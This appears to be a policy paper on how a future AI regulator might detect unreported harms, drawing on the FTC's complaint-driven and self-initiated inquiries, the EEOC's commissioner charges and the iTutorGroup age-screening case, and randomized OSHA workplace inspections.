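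When an AI harm is blamed on something else, the evidence linking it to AI is usually in the developer's records, which may show, for example, that an account asked for thousands of versions of the same scam message. An AI regulator could collect reports of suspicious scams from banks and the police, then use a compulsory information order to require developers to identify which reports match misuse on their systems.

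Once a regulator knows roughly which harms go unreported, it can also respond better to the complaints it receives. Weil proposed that the Wage and Hour Division sort industries by how often workers complain and how often employers break the law, then investigate complaints most thoroughly in industries with many violations but few complaints. Complaints from industries with few violations would get less time, however many arrived.

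There are too few frontier developers to sort them this way, but an AI regulator could sort harms instead. If it assigned staff by complaint volume, most would handle users' complaints about refused requests and almost none would investigate laboratories. Under Weil's principle, one credible report from a laboratory employee would justify a full inquiry, including a demand for the company's internal safety reports, while fifty complaints about refusals might need only a letter to the developer.

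## The Federal Trade Commission's record

The FTC has been able to open inquiries without a complaint since Congress created it in 1914, but for decades most of its consumer cases began with complaints sent by mail. In the 1970s it targeted whole industries, and Congress responded by limiting some of its powers. The FTC now uses both complaints and its own inquiries to find cases. Researchers can compare the two methods within one agency, although the law, the budget and the leadership also changed over time.

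### What each tool requires

The FTC may by statute "prosecute any inquiry necessary to its duties" anywhere in the United States (FTC, 2025). Each of its investigative tools also has its own conditions.

| Tool | What the FTC needs first | What it obtains | If the recipient refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 6(b) order | A decision by the commissioners; no suspected violation | Special reports and written answers | A court can order compliance, and a daily penalty starts 30 days after a notice of default |
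| Civil investigative demand | Reason to believe the recipient may hold relevant material, and a suspected violation to name | Documents, objects, written answers and testimony | The FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand |
| Consumer Sentinel | Nothing | Complaints that people have already made | Does not apply |

The commissioners can use Section 6(b) for studies that have no law enforcement purpose, and can publish the results if they leave out trade secrets and confidential business information. Staff therefore combine or anonymise much of what companies tell them, so the published reports are less specific than the evidence behind them.

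The FTC's civil investigative demands date from the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980. The agency need not suspect the recipient of anything, so it can also send a demand to a supplier or a former employee who may hold useful records. But every demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law that applies to it, so the staff must have a suspicion they can put in writing, whatever its source.

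Recipients that object to either kind of order can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel it. Some go to court, as the watchdog group Media Matters did in 2025.

FTC staff can search complaint data for companies that attract many complaints without taking any legal step, though the data have the gaps that Raval measured. According to the law firm Cooley (2017), the FTC's consumer protection bureau received over 3 million complaints in 2016, excluding those about the Do Not Call Registry. The firm says staff also open investigations because of what they learn in other cases, requests from Congress or other agencies, their own experience as shoppers, and checks on an industry after the FTC issues new guidance.

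### The mailbag

At the FTC, a complaint is the formal charge that the commissioners issue against a company, so the staff called the public's letters "applications for complaint". The commissioners never had to act on these letters. The FTC Act tells the commissioners to bring a case only when it would serve the public interest. In *The Consumer and the Federal Trade Commission*, Cox, Fellmeth and Schulz (1969) explain that Congress included this condition so that the agency could plan its enforcement without pursuing every grievance.

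The staff made little use of this freedom. Chairman Paul Rand Dixon told a Senate subcommittee in 1968 that about 9,000 letters arrived each year, and that "we have not as yet dared to say to anyone" that other matters were more important than theirs. The FTC (1967) had admitted in an annual report that its caseload was "haphazard" and came "over the transom", meaning that the agency had not gone looking for it.

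Edward Cox, Robert Fellmeth and John Schulz belonged to a group of seven, mostly law students, whom the consumer advocate Ralph Nader brought to Washington in the summer of 1968. The group did forty interviews inside the FTC and twenty-five outside it. They called the agency's reliance on letters of complaint "mailbag notice" and argued that it would miss most deception, because consumers often fail to notice deception or to trace it to a product. Someone who lost a small sum also had no reason to write, since the FTC could not then get the money back.

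The agency also relied on competitors to report each other. Cox and colleagues thought this equally weak, because an honest company that complained would lose business for years while the FTC litigated. They also argued that companies selling similar products do not want to publicise a drawback they all share, and gave cigarettes as the classic example.

The problem was clearest in poor city neighbourhoods. The FTC had studied consumer deception in Washington, D.C., at Senator Warren Magnuson's insistence, and Cox and colleagues used the study as evidence that victims of deception did not write to the agency. These victims expected nothing better, had no lawyers and had never heard of the FTC. The agency's own monitoring supplied only 10% of its investigation targets.

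The commission also did not treat all the letters it received equally. According to Cox and colleagues, a letter from a favoured Congressman was sure to get some action. In a sample of 248 orders, 30 were against businesses within about thirty miles of Washington, a concentration they linked to the personal problems of Congressmen who lived there. They also described a case that occupied the commissioners and staff for more than four years, over whether a watchband maker had to disclose that a small chain in its product was foreign.

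A more conservative body soon reached conclusions similar to those of Nader's group, which had set out to be provocative. At President Nixon's request, the American Bar Association (ABA) appointed sixteen lawyers, professors and economists, chaired by the antitrust lawyer Miles Kirkpatrick, to appraise the agency. Their report of September 1969 appears in full in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Miles W. Kirkpatrick* (1970). They blamed the many trivial labelling cases on the "passive mailbag approach" and on the agency's failure to set priorities. The FTC had charged companies with failing to disclose that "Navy shoes" did not come from the Navy and that "Havana" cigars were not entirely Cuban. It often acted for one group of companies against another in disputes of little interest to consumers.

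The ABA commission also described how the agency handled the more than 12,000 letters it now received each year. A staff member, usually a junior one, decided whether to investigate each letter. Staff were to open a file if they planned to contact the company, send the matter to a field office or spend eight hours on it. The manual's criteria did not include how serious the violation was or how many people it affected. More than half of the investigations the agency closed each year ended for reasons such as a lack of evidence, a trivial violation or insufficient public interest.

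A survey described in the ABA report suggests how much the complaint letters missed. The FTC normally checked whether advertisers were obeying its past orders only when someone complained, but more than fifteen years earlier staff had surveyed them systematically. They opened penalty investigations in 25% of the cases and began penalty proceedings in half of those, or about one case in eight. In the ten years to 1969, the agency issued 2,758 orders of all kinds. At the same rate, about 345 of them would have led to penalty proceedings, but the FTC referred only 44 cases to the Justice Department for penalties or enforcement in five years. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the survey was old and may not have been representative.

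The ABA's figures do not show that the staff's own searches would always have found something better. Between 1961 and 1969, the number of investigations opened each year fell as follows:

| Bureau | 1961 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint of Trade | 884 | 181 |
| Deceptive Practices | 899 | 192 |
| Textiles and Furs | 241 | 238 |
| Total | 2,024 | 611 |

The textile bureau enforced the labelling laws for wool, fur and other fabrics, and its share of investigations rose from 12% to 39%. Cox and colleagues note that this work included inspections, so the agency was looking for mislabelled garments itself as well as responding to complaint letters. Nearly 100 people worked in the bureau, while twelve lawyers in another division handled cigarette advertising, car warranties, encyclopedia sales and several other subjects. The inspectors could count on finding violations, but the ABA commission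 doubted that correcting thousands of them did consumers much good. An agency that replaces complaint letters with inspections can waste just as much effort if it inspects the wrong things.

Both groups wanted the FTC to look for deception on its own initiative. The ABA commission proposed task forces in major cities to pursue local fraud, and a much stronger planning office. The existing office had consisted of a review officer, an economist and a secretary, and the officer had died almost a year earlier and not been replaced. In July 1970 the FTC reorganised and set up a new planning office, which it said would help "eliminate the pursuit of the trivial". The number of investigations approved for formal charges rose from 243 in fiscal 1970 to 318 in 1971, according to the FTC's next annual report, but these figures don't show whether the cases were more important.

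### Taking on whole industries

The FTC had already acted without waiting for complaint letters in 1964. As MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz recount in *Three Rules and a Constitution*, the Surgeon General reported on 11 January that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and a week later the commissioners proposed a rule requiring health warnings. The final rule, issued in July, would have required companies to state in every advertisement and on every pack that smoking could cause death. Smokers' letters could hardly have revealed the danger, because no individual smoker could tell what had caused their illness.

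Congress asked the FTC to hold off on its cigarette warning rule, then replaced it with a law. The law required a milder warning on packs, that smoking "may be hazardous", and barred the FTC from requiring anything more on the label. The rule never took effect, but in 1972 the Supreme Court adopted its definition of an unfair practice, confirming that the agency had broad powers beyond existing consumer and competition law. In 1975 Congress set out a formal procedure for writing rules against unfair or deceptive practices across an industry.

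The agency also brought competition cases against the structure of entire markets. *The FTC in the 1980's* names breakfast cereal, car manufacturing and oil. Unlike a misleading label, this kind of harm produces few useful letters, because shoppers cannot see whether cereal would be cheaper if more companies made it. It is also hard to prove. The FTC charged the leading cereal makers in 1972 and gave up the case ten years later. *How To End the Endless Delay at the FTC* describes how the companies' lawyers filed many motions that each needed a ruling before the trial could begin, then later asked the commissioners to dismiss the case for lack of a speedy trial.

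Advertising to children caused the most trouble. In 1978 the staff proposed limits on television commercials, mainly to reduce how much sugar children ate. The options included banning all advertising during programmes aimed at children under 8, and banning advertisements for the sugary products most likely to cause tooth decay during programmes for under-12s. The staff reasoned that young children were too gullible to judge commercials, and such children were also unlikely to complain. Michael Pertschuk, the FTC's chairman at the time, opens his lecture *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981) with an editorial that accused the agency of becoming "a great national nanny".

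Pertschuk had been chief counsel to the Senate Commerce Committee, and observers expected him to keep Congress on the agency's side. According to *The FTC Under Siege* (1980), a critical article in the magazine *Regulation*, few agencies had lost favour with Congress and the public more quickly. Manufacturers, grocery companies and home builders had by then joined a campaign for a legislative veto, which would let Congress cancel the agency's rules without passing a new law. In November 1979 the House voted 321 to 63 for a version that, as Suitts (1980) explains in *Federal Trade Commission*, would have let either chamber halt any FTC action unless the other objected within 30 days.

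The 1980 Act was milder. It let Congress cancel a rule only if both chambers agreed, and it barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for the children's advertising rule. For three years, the agency also could not start any new advertising rule on that basis. The FTC dropped the children's rule in 1981. MacLeod and colleagues explain that the agency could not conclude that a ban would achieve its purpose or avoid suppressing many useful advertisements.

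When Carter (1980) signed the Act, he welcomed the agency's first specific authorisation in three years but called the legislative veto unsatisfactory. The veto lasted until 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. An appendix in the case lists the FTC provision, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, points out.

Congress mostly restricted what the FTC could do after an investigation. It left the agency free to investigate without a complaint, with one exception. The FTC may study the insurance business only if a majority of the Senate or House commerce committee asks it to, and that permission expires at the end of the Congress in which the committee made the request. The FTC therefore can't start these studies on its own initiative and depends on a request from politicians, whom insurers can lobby.

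The reaction also fits McCubbins and Schwartz's account of political credit. A case that begins with a complaint letter has at least one grateful supporter and usually offends one small seller. A rule for a whole industry offends many large companies, while the people it would help may not know that it exists. The staff's proposals may also have been too broad, as the agency concluded about the children's rule. A regulator that chooses its own cases needs stronger evidence than one that answers complaints, because it has fewer allies if it is wrong.

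### Three Section 6(b) studies

In February 2020 the FTC used Section 6(b) to order Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to report the companies they had bought over the previous decade without having to notify the government. American law requires advance notice only of certain large mergers. The study took nineteen months and found 616 such deals, according to a summary in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). About 65% were worth between $1 million and $25 million, but 94 were above the size threshold and went unreported because of exemptions or other criteria. More than three-quarters of the deals included clauses that stopped founders and key employees from competing with the buyer.

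Complaints could not have produced that count, because customers rarely know who has bought a start-up, and its founders have just been paid and have little reason to complain. The study gave the agency evidence about deals that its notification system was designed to leave out. After the FTC published the study, its chair, Lina Khan, called for a closer look at the reporting rules and at loopholes that let deals escape review.

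The AI partnerships study began in January 2024, after press reports that cloud computing companies had invested billions of dollars in AI developers. The FTC sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet, and FTC technology staff put the total invested in the partnerships at more than $20 billion. The orders asked for:

- the agreements and the reasons for them
- their practical effects, including on product releases and governance
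- analyses of their effect on competition
- information on competition for chips, staff and other inputs
- anything the companies had told other governments

The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the staff published their report on 17 January 2025, almost exactly a year after the orders.

The public already knew the approximate size of the investments, and the FTC staff added details from contracts and internal documents. At least one partnership effectively prevented the developer from releasing a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. One company had said publicly that its investment was separate from the developer's promise to buy cloud services, but internal documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" that would let it learn how to build advanced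 models itself. Cloud companies also had access to confidential information about their partners' finances and the performance of their models.

Chatbot users cannot see these terms, and even a rival that suspects they exist has no access to the contracts. But the staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They found that the developers received larger discounts on computing than some that cloud companies advertised. They could not say whether other large customers had negotiated equally good prices, because the orders had not requested that information.

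The study immediately led to an argument about what its findings meant. Khan said in an FTC press release that the partnerships could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of essential inputs. The Lexington Institute, a think tank critical of the study, concluded in *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* that the agency had found nothing. The study could not fully support either reading. It was not designed to prove a violation, so the absence of one is little evidence of whether the partnerships harm competition.

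In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) said he voted to publish the study because the companies' documents had given "valuable insights". He told readers to skip the staff's speculation about future effects, since three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. This is a fair limit on what such a study can show. But the critics on the Commission still accepted the value of the documents, which only a compulsory order could have obtained.

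The FTC began its next AI study in September 2025, when Ferguson was chairman. It ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to report on their companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or emotional connection. The commissioners approved the orders 3–0, and the *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to answer. The questions covered advertising, safety, the effects on children and teenagers, how companies enforce their own age limits, and how they handle personal information from conversations.

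Legally, the FTC started this study on its own initiative, but it was responding to concerns others had raised. *AI companion bots* (2025), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of how these products affect children's mental health. Her statement, quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *FTC probes AI 'friendship' chatbots for risks to kids*, cites reports of alarming conversations with young users and reports that employees may have warned their companies about releasing chatbots without enough protection. Insiders' concerns had therefore reached the FTC through the press.

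The orders extended those concerns beyond the companies in the news. Seven companies had to answer the same questions, so the FTC could compare their safeguards and learn about products that had not yet caused a scandal. The agency does not appear to have published any findings, and in August 2026 its page for the orders still showed only their title.

### Speed and leadership

The FTC was often slow whichever way a case began. In 1969, 52% of the deceptive practices bureau's pending investigations were more than two years old. The ABA commission traced the case of Geritol, a tonic advertised as a treatment for tiredness. The investigation began in 1959, and the FTC's commissioners issued an order about six years later. In March 1969 the commissioners found that some of the commercials still violated the order, but they did not seek penalties. Studies that the agency initiated could also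 stall. It announced one on cold remedy advertising in 1962 and had published nothing from it seven years later.

The modern studies were faster because they were narrow and the FTC did not have to prove a violation. Ferguson thought a quick, limited study might have been the right choice for an industry changing so fast. Even so, some of the evidence was out of date before publication. Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, two months after the companies had finished supplying information. A year is short for a federal study, but an AI developer can release several models in that time, so a regulator that wants to prevent accidents cannot rely on annual studies alone.

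Leadership had more effect on which subjects the agency chose. The ABA commission mainly blamed the FTC's leaders for its failures and asked for a chairman strong enough to resist pressure from Congress, the White House and business. Nixon later nominated Kirkpatrick, the ABA commission's chairman, to lead the FTC. The agency pursued the children's advertising rule under Pertschuk and dropped it the year his chairmanship ended.

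More recent chairs have disagreed less about using the FTC's study power than about where to use it. Joe Simons, a Republican, ordered the acquisitions study, and under Khan, a Democrat, the FTC voted 5–0 to publish it. Khan's FTC then studied market power in AI and released its findings three days before the presidency changed hands. Squire Patton Boggs observed in *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025) that the incoming majority's statements already hinted at its priorities. Under Ferguson, the FTC used the same power to ask about children's safety.

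A study can survive a change of leadership once the companies have received their orders, but a study of a new subject needs commissioners who want to pursue it. Complaints keep arriving whoever is in charge, and a legislator or journalist can later ask why hundreds of them about one company led to nothing. If the commissioners never order a study, there is usually no record of what it would have found, so outsiders have much less evidence that the agency neglected a problem.

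## The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's record

The FTC can open an inquiry into almost any company it chooses, but the EEOC's power to do so depends on which law an employer may have broken. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, lets the EEOC investigate only after someone has filed a charge, though that person may be one of its own commissioners. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Equal Pay Act, its field offices can open a "directed investigation" without any charge, so the same investigators work both with and without a charge requirement.

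### Two designs in one agency

The difference arose because Congress built Title VII around the individual charge but modelled enforcement of the equal pay and age discrimination laws on wage law, which lets federal investigators examine an employer's records without waiting for a complaint. The EEOC took over those two laws from the Labor Department in 1979. Three later laws, on disability, genetic information and pregnancy, follow Title VII's enforcement model.

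| Route | Laws | Who can start it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's charge | All of them | A worker, or someone acting for one | A signed statement alleging discrimination |
| Commissioner charge | Title VII, disability, genetic information, pregnancy | Any one commissioner | A signed statement of the facts alleged |
| Directed investigation | Age discrimination, equal pay | A district director | No charge |

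Before the EEOC investigates, a worker sends an inquiry, usually online, and an EEOC employee interviews them. If the worker then signs a charge, staff sort it into one of three categories, which GAO's *Oversight of the Length of the Charge Intake Process Is Needed* (2022) describes. An A charge is probably well founded, a B charge needs more information, and staff can dismiss a C charge almost at once because they already know enough to expect it to fail. Of the charges the EEOC closed in fiscal year 2021, 64% ended with a finding of no reasonable cause.

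A commissioner charge needs only one commissioner's signature. *Commissioner Charges*, a guide on the EEOC's website, explains that field offices send their proposals to the commissioners in rotation until one signs. If nobody signs, the proposal lapses. A commissioner can also write a charge without a proposal from staff, and anyone outside the agency can send information to an office in the hope of prompting a charge.

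The commissioner must state the facts clearly but does not have to show that they are true. In 1964 Congress required "reasonable cause" to believe that the employer had broken the law, but it dropped that condition in 1972. The field office investigates the charge as it would a worker's, with the same power to issue subpoenas. The commissioner who signed the charge takes no part in deciding whether the evidence points to discrimination.

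Directed investigations involve even less procedure, because a district director can open one without asking a commissioner. The employment lawyer Paul Patten notes in *EEOC Offers Webpage on Commissioner Charges, Directed Investigations* that they often concern job advertisements or the pay of a current employee who does not want the company to learn their name. In these pay cases, a worker has in effect complained, but the employer sees only an agency inquiry. An AI regulator could protect a lab employee in the same way, although managers may still guess the source if only a few people knew about the problem.

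### How often commissioners act

The EEOC has published the number of commissioner charges for each fiscal year, which runs from October to September:

| 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 15 | 17 | 11 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 29 | 35 | 33 | 17 |

The median for 2015 to 2024 was 14.5 a year, far below 1% of all charges. The figure for 2025 comes from the EEOC's *FY 2027 Agency Performance Plan and FY 2025 Agency Performance Report* (2026), which also lists 49 directed investigations and 88,201 new charges. The agency therefore started about one in 1,300 new cases on its own initiative in 2025. It does not appear to have published a count for fiscal 2026.

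Commissioners filed almost ten times as many charges in 2022 as in 2021, though their powers had not changed. That was the most in twenty years, according to the law firm NT Lakis, and they filed even more the next year. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Commissioner Charge Hike Puts More Power in Members' Hands* (2024) reported that commissioners were pursuing issues that concerned them even when their party was in the minority. Andrea Lucas, who now chairs the agency, filed more charges than any other commissioner from 2022 to 2024. By contrast, FTC commissioners decide together whether to issue Section 6(b) orders.

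Letting one commissioner act alone means the power can be used even when a majority would rather not use it. It also makes the choice of targets depend on the interests of individual commissioners, and some recent uses, including a subpoena to Nike, are in dispute.

The fall to 17 charges in 2025 coincided with President Trump's firing of two commissioners, which left only two in office and no quorum (DeGroff, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025). One commissioner can still sign a charge without a quorum, but the firings halved the number of people who could do so. The figures cannot show how much of the decline this explains.

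Few commissioner charges lead to lawsuits. The EEOC counts eight lawsuits based on them from 2015 to 2024, when commissioners filed 169 charges. Patten, using data the agency had released earlier, counted nine from 2015 to 2019 alone. The two figures conflict, but even Patten's count averages fewer than two a year. Some charges filed since 2022 may still lead to lawsuits, since investigations take time.

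The EEOC rarely sues in any type of case, however. In fiscal 2025 it filed 94 discrimination suits, or about one for every 940 new charges. Three of the 94 came from commissioner charges or directed investigations, which the agency starts itself. These made up 3% of its suits but less than 0.1% of its new cases. This does not prove that the agency finds better cases than workers do, because commissioners and directors can choose cases with strong evidence or many victims.

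A count of lawsuits also leaves out settlements. In one case started by a commissioner, an expensive restaurant chain that had allegedly failed to recruit and hire women as servers agreed to pay $500,000 and change its hiring practices. Columbia University's $21 million settlement in 2025 resolved several charges of antisemitism, including one that Lucas had filed as a commissioner.

### The 2006 diagnosis

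In 2005 the EEOC set up a task force under Commissioner Leslie Silverman to find out why it did so little about systemic discrimination, meaning policies or patterns that affect a whole company, industry, profession or area. Silverman and fourteen employees surveyed managers in every district and met with investigators, lawyers, business representatives and academics. They concluded that the agency did not consistently look for systemic discrimination and usually focused on the individual allegations in workers' charges (EEOC 2006).

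The law allowed the EEOC to pursue systemic cases, but more than 90% of its district offices told the task force that their workload kept them from assigning staff to such cases, and 85% of the managers who responded cited a lack of incentives. District directors had had no goals for systemic work since about 1994, but they did have goals for reducing the backlog of charges. An investigator who spent months developing a commissioner charge would fall behind on the work that counted towards those goals.

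Misunderstandings made this worse. Some field staff wrongly believed a proposed commissioner charge needed several layers of review at headquarters, and others thought commissioners were reluctant to sign. Lawyers for workers said some offices discouraged people from alleging discrimination against a whole group, or refused to accept such allegations.

The EEOC also made poor use of information it already had. Private employers with at least 100 employees must send it an annual form, the EEO-1, which breaks down their workforce by race, sex and national origin in each job category. The agency had not linked these forms to its database of charges, and most investigators could not search charges nationwide from their desks, so an investigator in one city might not know that workers elsewhere had filed similar charges against the same employer.

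From about 1979, each EEOC district office had a unit of four to six investigators who developed and investigated commissioner charges. The EEOC phased out these units in the mid to late 1990s, after introducing a system for sorting workers' charges by priority. The task force wanted commissioner charges and directed investigations to become a regular part of enforcement again. It recommended linking the data, naming experts to help field offices with proposals, and rewarding managers for two years if a commissioner approved their proposals.

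The EEOC has only partly solved the staffing problem. It aims to have at least two staff dedicated to systemic work in each district by fiscal 2026, fewer than the old units had, and it reported only partial progress in every year from 2022 to 2025. It met its training target, with 93.7% of investigators and trial lawyers attending a course on systemic discrimination in 2025. None of the seven performance measures for its enforcement goal counts the violations it found without a charge.

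### Results of the systemic programme

The systemic programme has nevertheless grown by some measures. These figures come from the EEOC's *Fiscal Year 2023 Agency Performance Report*, its report for 2025 and its count of commissioner charges:

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New charges | 81,055 | 88,201 |
| Commissioner charges | 35 | 17 |
| Systemic investigations resolved | More than 370 | 444 |
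| Money obtained from them | More than $29 million | More than $55 million |
| Discrimination lawsuits filed | 143 | 94 |
| Systemic lawsuits filed | 25 | 6 |

The $55 million went to 1,823 workers, an average of about $30,000 each. The total was about 115% higher than in 2024, but one large settlement can change the total a lot. If the EEOC counted the Columbia settlement as systemic, that case alone would explain about 70% of the increase.

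Systemic lawsuits fell by three-quarters over the same two years. The law firm Littler (2026) estimates that the agency filed about 97 suits of all kinds in fiscal 2026, so the total has not recovered.

Most of the 444 investigations probably began with a worker's charge, since the agency opened only 66 cases of its own in 2025. An investigator can widen one worker's charge to cover everyone affected by the same policy. Much of the systemic programme's success therefore comes from extending complaints beyond the person who made them. An AI regulator could do the same, for example by responding to one user's complaint with a demand for records on every user treated similarly.

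Widening cases takes staff, and GAO reports that the EEOC went from 2,505 full-time positions in 2011 to 1,927 in 2021. When investigators spend time on cases the agency has chosen, they have less time for workers' charges. In *The EEOC Is Failing Workers While Hunting for Discrimination Claims*, Covert (2026) reports that three people inside the EEOC said staff were closing workers' claims quickly to make room for the chair's priorities.

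### How iTutorGroup's rule came to light

A case about automated hiring shows how much can depend on one complainant. iTutorGroup, a group of three companies, hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC (2022) sued, alleging that in 2020 the group programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that the software turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age.

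According to the EEOC's complaint, as reported by the trade publication HR Dive, an applicant to iTutorGroup was rejected immediately after applying with her real date of birth. About a day later she applied again, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview. She then filed a charge. The EEOC sued in May 2022 after settlement talks failed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* covers the case through its settlement.

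In the *Consent Decree* (2023) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, the companies agreed to pay $365,000, an average of at most about $1,800 per rejected applicant. They may not ask applicants for a date of birth before offering a job. They denied wrongdoing and maintained that the tutors were independent contractors, whom the age discrimination law does not protect. By then they had stopped hiring tutors in the United States. According to the decree, this one applicant's charge "served as the basis for this case".

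Because the case concerned age, the EEOC could have opened a directed investigation without her complaint, but it had no reason to choose this company. Employers report their employees' race, sex and national origin on the EEO-1 form, but not their age, and the form doesn't cover the applicants the software rejected. Each of the other applicants saw only their own rejection, which looked like any other.

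No one can know how likely such a test was, but a rough calculation gives a sense of the risk. Suppose each of 200 rejected applicants had a 1-in-200 chance of testing the software and then complaining. The chance that none would is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance, the chance of no complaint rises to 82%, and the rule would probably have stayed in place until the company changed it for its own reasons.

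The applicant was also lucky that the rule was so crude. The software simply asked for a date of birth and applied a cut-off, as Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out, although news reports often called this the EEOC's first case of AI discrimination in hiring. If a machine-learning system had instead offered interviews to 30% of younger applicants and 20% of equally qualified older ones, an older applicant who applied twice, the second time with a false age, would see a rejection followed by an interview 24% of the time (0.8 × 0.3). With no discrimination and a 30% chance each time, she would see the same result 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3), so her test would give her almost no evidence either way.

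Detecting that difference reliably would take about 290 applications of each kind, assuming the usual statistical standards. No job seeker will send that many, but an agency could, or it could order the company to produce the scores its software gave to past applicants. In May 2023 the EEOC trained field staff to identify and investigate systemic discrimination by AI, and estimated that at least 90% of investigators and trial lawyers attended. The training helps them recognise a case but not choose which of thousands of employers to test.

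### Reviews that needed no complaint

The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) took the opposite approach for companies that sold to the government. President Johnson's Executive Order 11246, issued in 1965, barred federal contractors from discriminating and required them to take active steps toward equal opportunity. The OFCCP examined contractors' plans and their hiring and pay records, and it could review a contractor without a complaint. Companies accepted this as a condition of selling to the government. A government that buys AI services could set a similar condition for developers, even without a general AI law.

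The programme was easy to end because it rested on an executive order. President Trump revoked the order on 21 January 2025, which removed the office's main mandate but left in place two statutes on disabled workers and veterans that the office also enforced. Commissioner charges rest on an Act of Congress, so a president cannot abolish them by revoking an order, but can reduce their use through the choice of commissioners.

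*Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (2006), by the sociologists Alexandra Kalev and Frank Dobbin, compares the effects of compliance reviews and discrimination lawsuits on several hundred private workplaces over about three decades. It uses the annual workforce reports to track who held management jobs. Women and black men gained management jobs after both reviews and lawsuits, but reviews had the stronger and more lasting effect. Kalev and Dobbin argue that a review changes a company's routines for hiring and promotion, while a lawsuit mainly makes discrimination more costly.

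The study is evidence that inspections can change behaviour, but it does not directly compare inspections with complaints. Very few workers' charges become lawsuits, and companies that are sued may differ from those the government chooses to review. The share of women or black people in management is an indirect measure of discrimination, because it depends partly on who applies and who stays. The reviewers also had a well-defined set of records to examine, while the evidence about a model's safety is less standardised.

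### What a rarely used power adds

The EEOC's record supports the view that the power to start cases does not by itself uncover hidden problems. Commissioner charges usually arise when a field office hears of a problem without receiving a charge, when an investigation turns up something outside the original charge, or when a commissioner learns of a possible violation. In each case, the agency has information about a possible problem before the charge is filed. Because the EEOC starts so few inquiries across the whole economy, employers also have little reason to fear one.

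Without the power, though, an investigator who found signs that a restaurant chain was refusing to hire women would have to wait for a rejected applicant to file a charge. In some cases no worker would ever file, so the power is worth having even if the agency uses it only a few times a year.

Seventeen commissioner charges a year can reach only a tiny fraction of American employers, but the same number of inquiries among a dozen frontier developers would average more than one per company. At that rate, each developer could expect questions about incidents that no outsider had noticed. An AI regulator would still need staff with time for this work. If it judged them mainly on how quickly they closed users' complaints, they would have the same reason to neglect self-initiated inquiries as the EEOC's district offices had in 2006.

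## What inspections find, and how to choose whom to inspect

Unlike the EEOC, some agencies regularly inspect thousands of factories, shops and banks without waiting for a complaint. Economists have measured the effects of these inspections, and their results help agencies decide whether inspections are worth their cost and whom to inspect.

To learn whether inspections work, researchers look for ones that an agency assigned by chance. Comparing inspected workplaces with the rest is misleading because inspectors often go where an accident has just happened, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries that the inspections did not cause. Injury rates also tend to fall back after a bad year, whether or not anyone visits.

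### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. The economists David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used this as a natural experiment and published the results in *Science* in 2012. They compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 uninspected firms from the same industries and regions, all with a single site and at least ten employees.

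In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Levine (2012) reported that after an inspection, firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than comparison firms. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the economists studied. They found no detectable harm to sales, payroll, employment or credit ratings, and 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others. Levine estimated, with many assumptions, that each inspection saved about $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years.

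The economists counted workers' compensation claims instead of the injuries that firms recorded in their own logs. Inspectors often find incomplete logs and order the firm to keep better ones, so a successful inspection can make recorded injuries rise. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after federal OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. An AI regulator that judged its inspections by the number of incident reports developers sent in afterwards could mistake better reporting for worse safety.

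The economists did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew firms, so they could not identify the eligible firms that were not drawn. They had to build their own comparison group, which may have included firms that inspectors had selected but chose not to visit. For this reason, the US Department of Labor's review of the study rated its causal evidence as moderate. The results cover only random inspections, not those that follow complaints, and they don't show whether the threat of inspection made other firms safer.

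### Better targeting by federal inspectors

The economists then studied a larger federal programme that had better records of its random selection. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme chose workplaces to inspect using injury rates that employers reported in an annual survey of 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces. OSHA put about 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates on a primary list and about 7,000 with the next-highest rates on a secondary list. Each area office entered the number of inspections it could manage, and software selected that many workplaces at random. Inspectors arrived unannounced.

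Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each OSHA inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They estimated the benefit at about $125,000 per inspection, or 35 times what it cost OSHA (quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, *Improving Regulatory Targeting*, 2024). That cost excludes what employers spent on making their workplaces safer.

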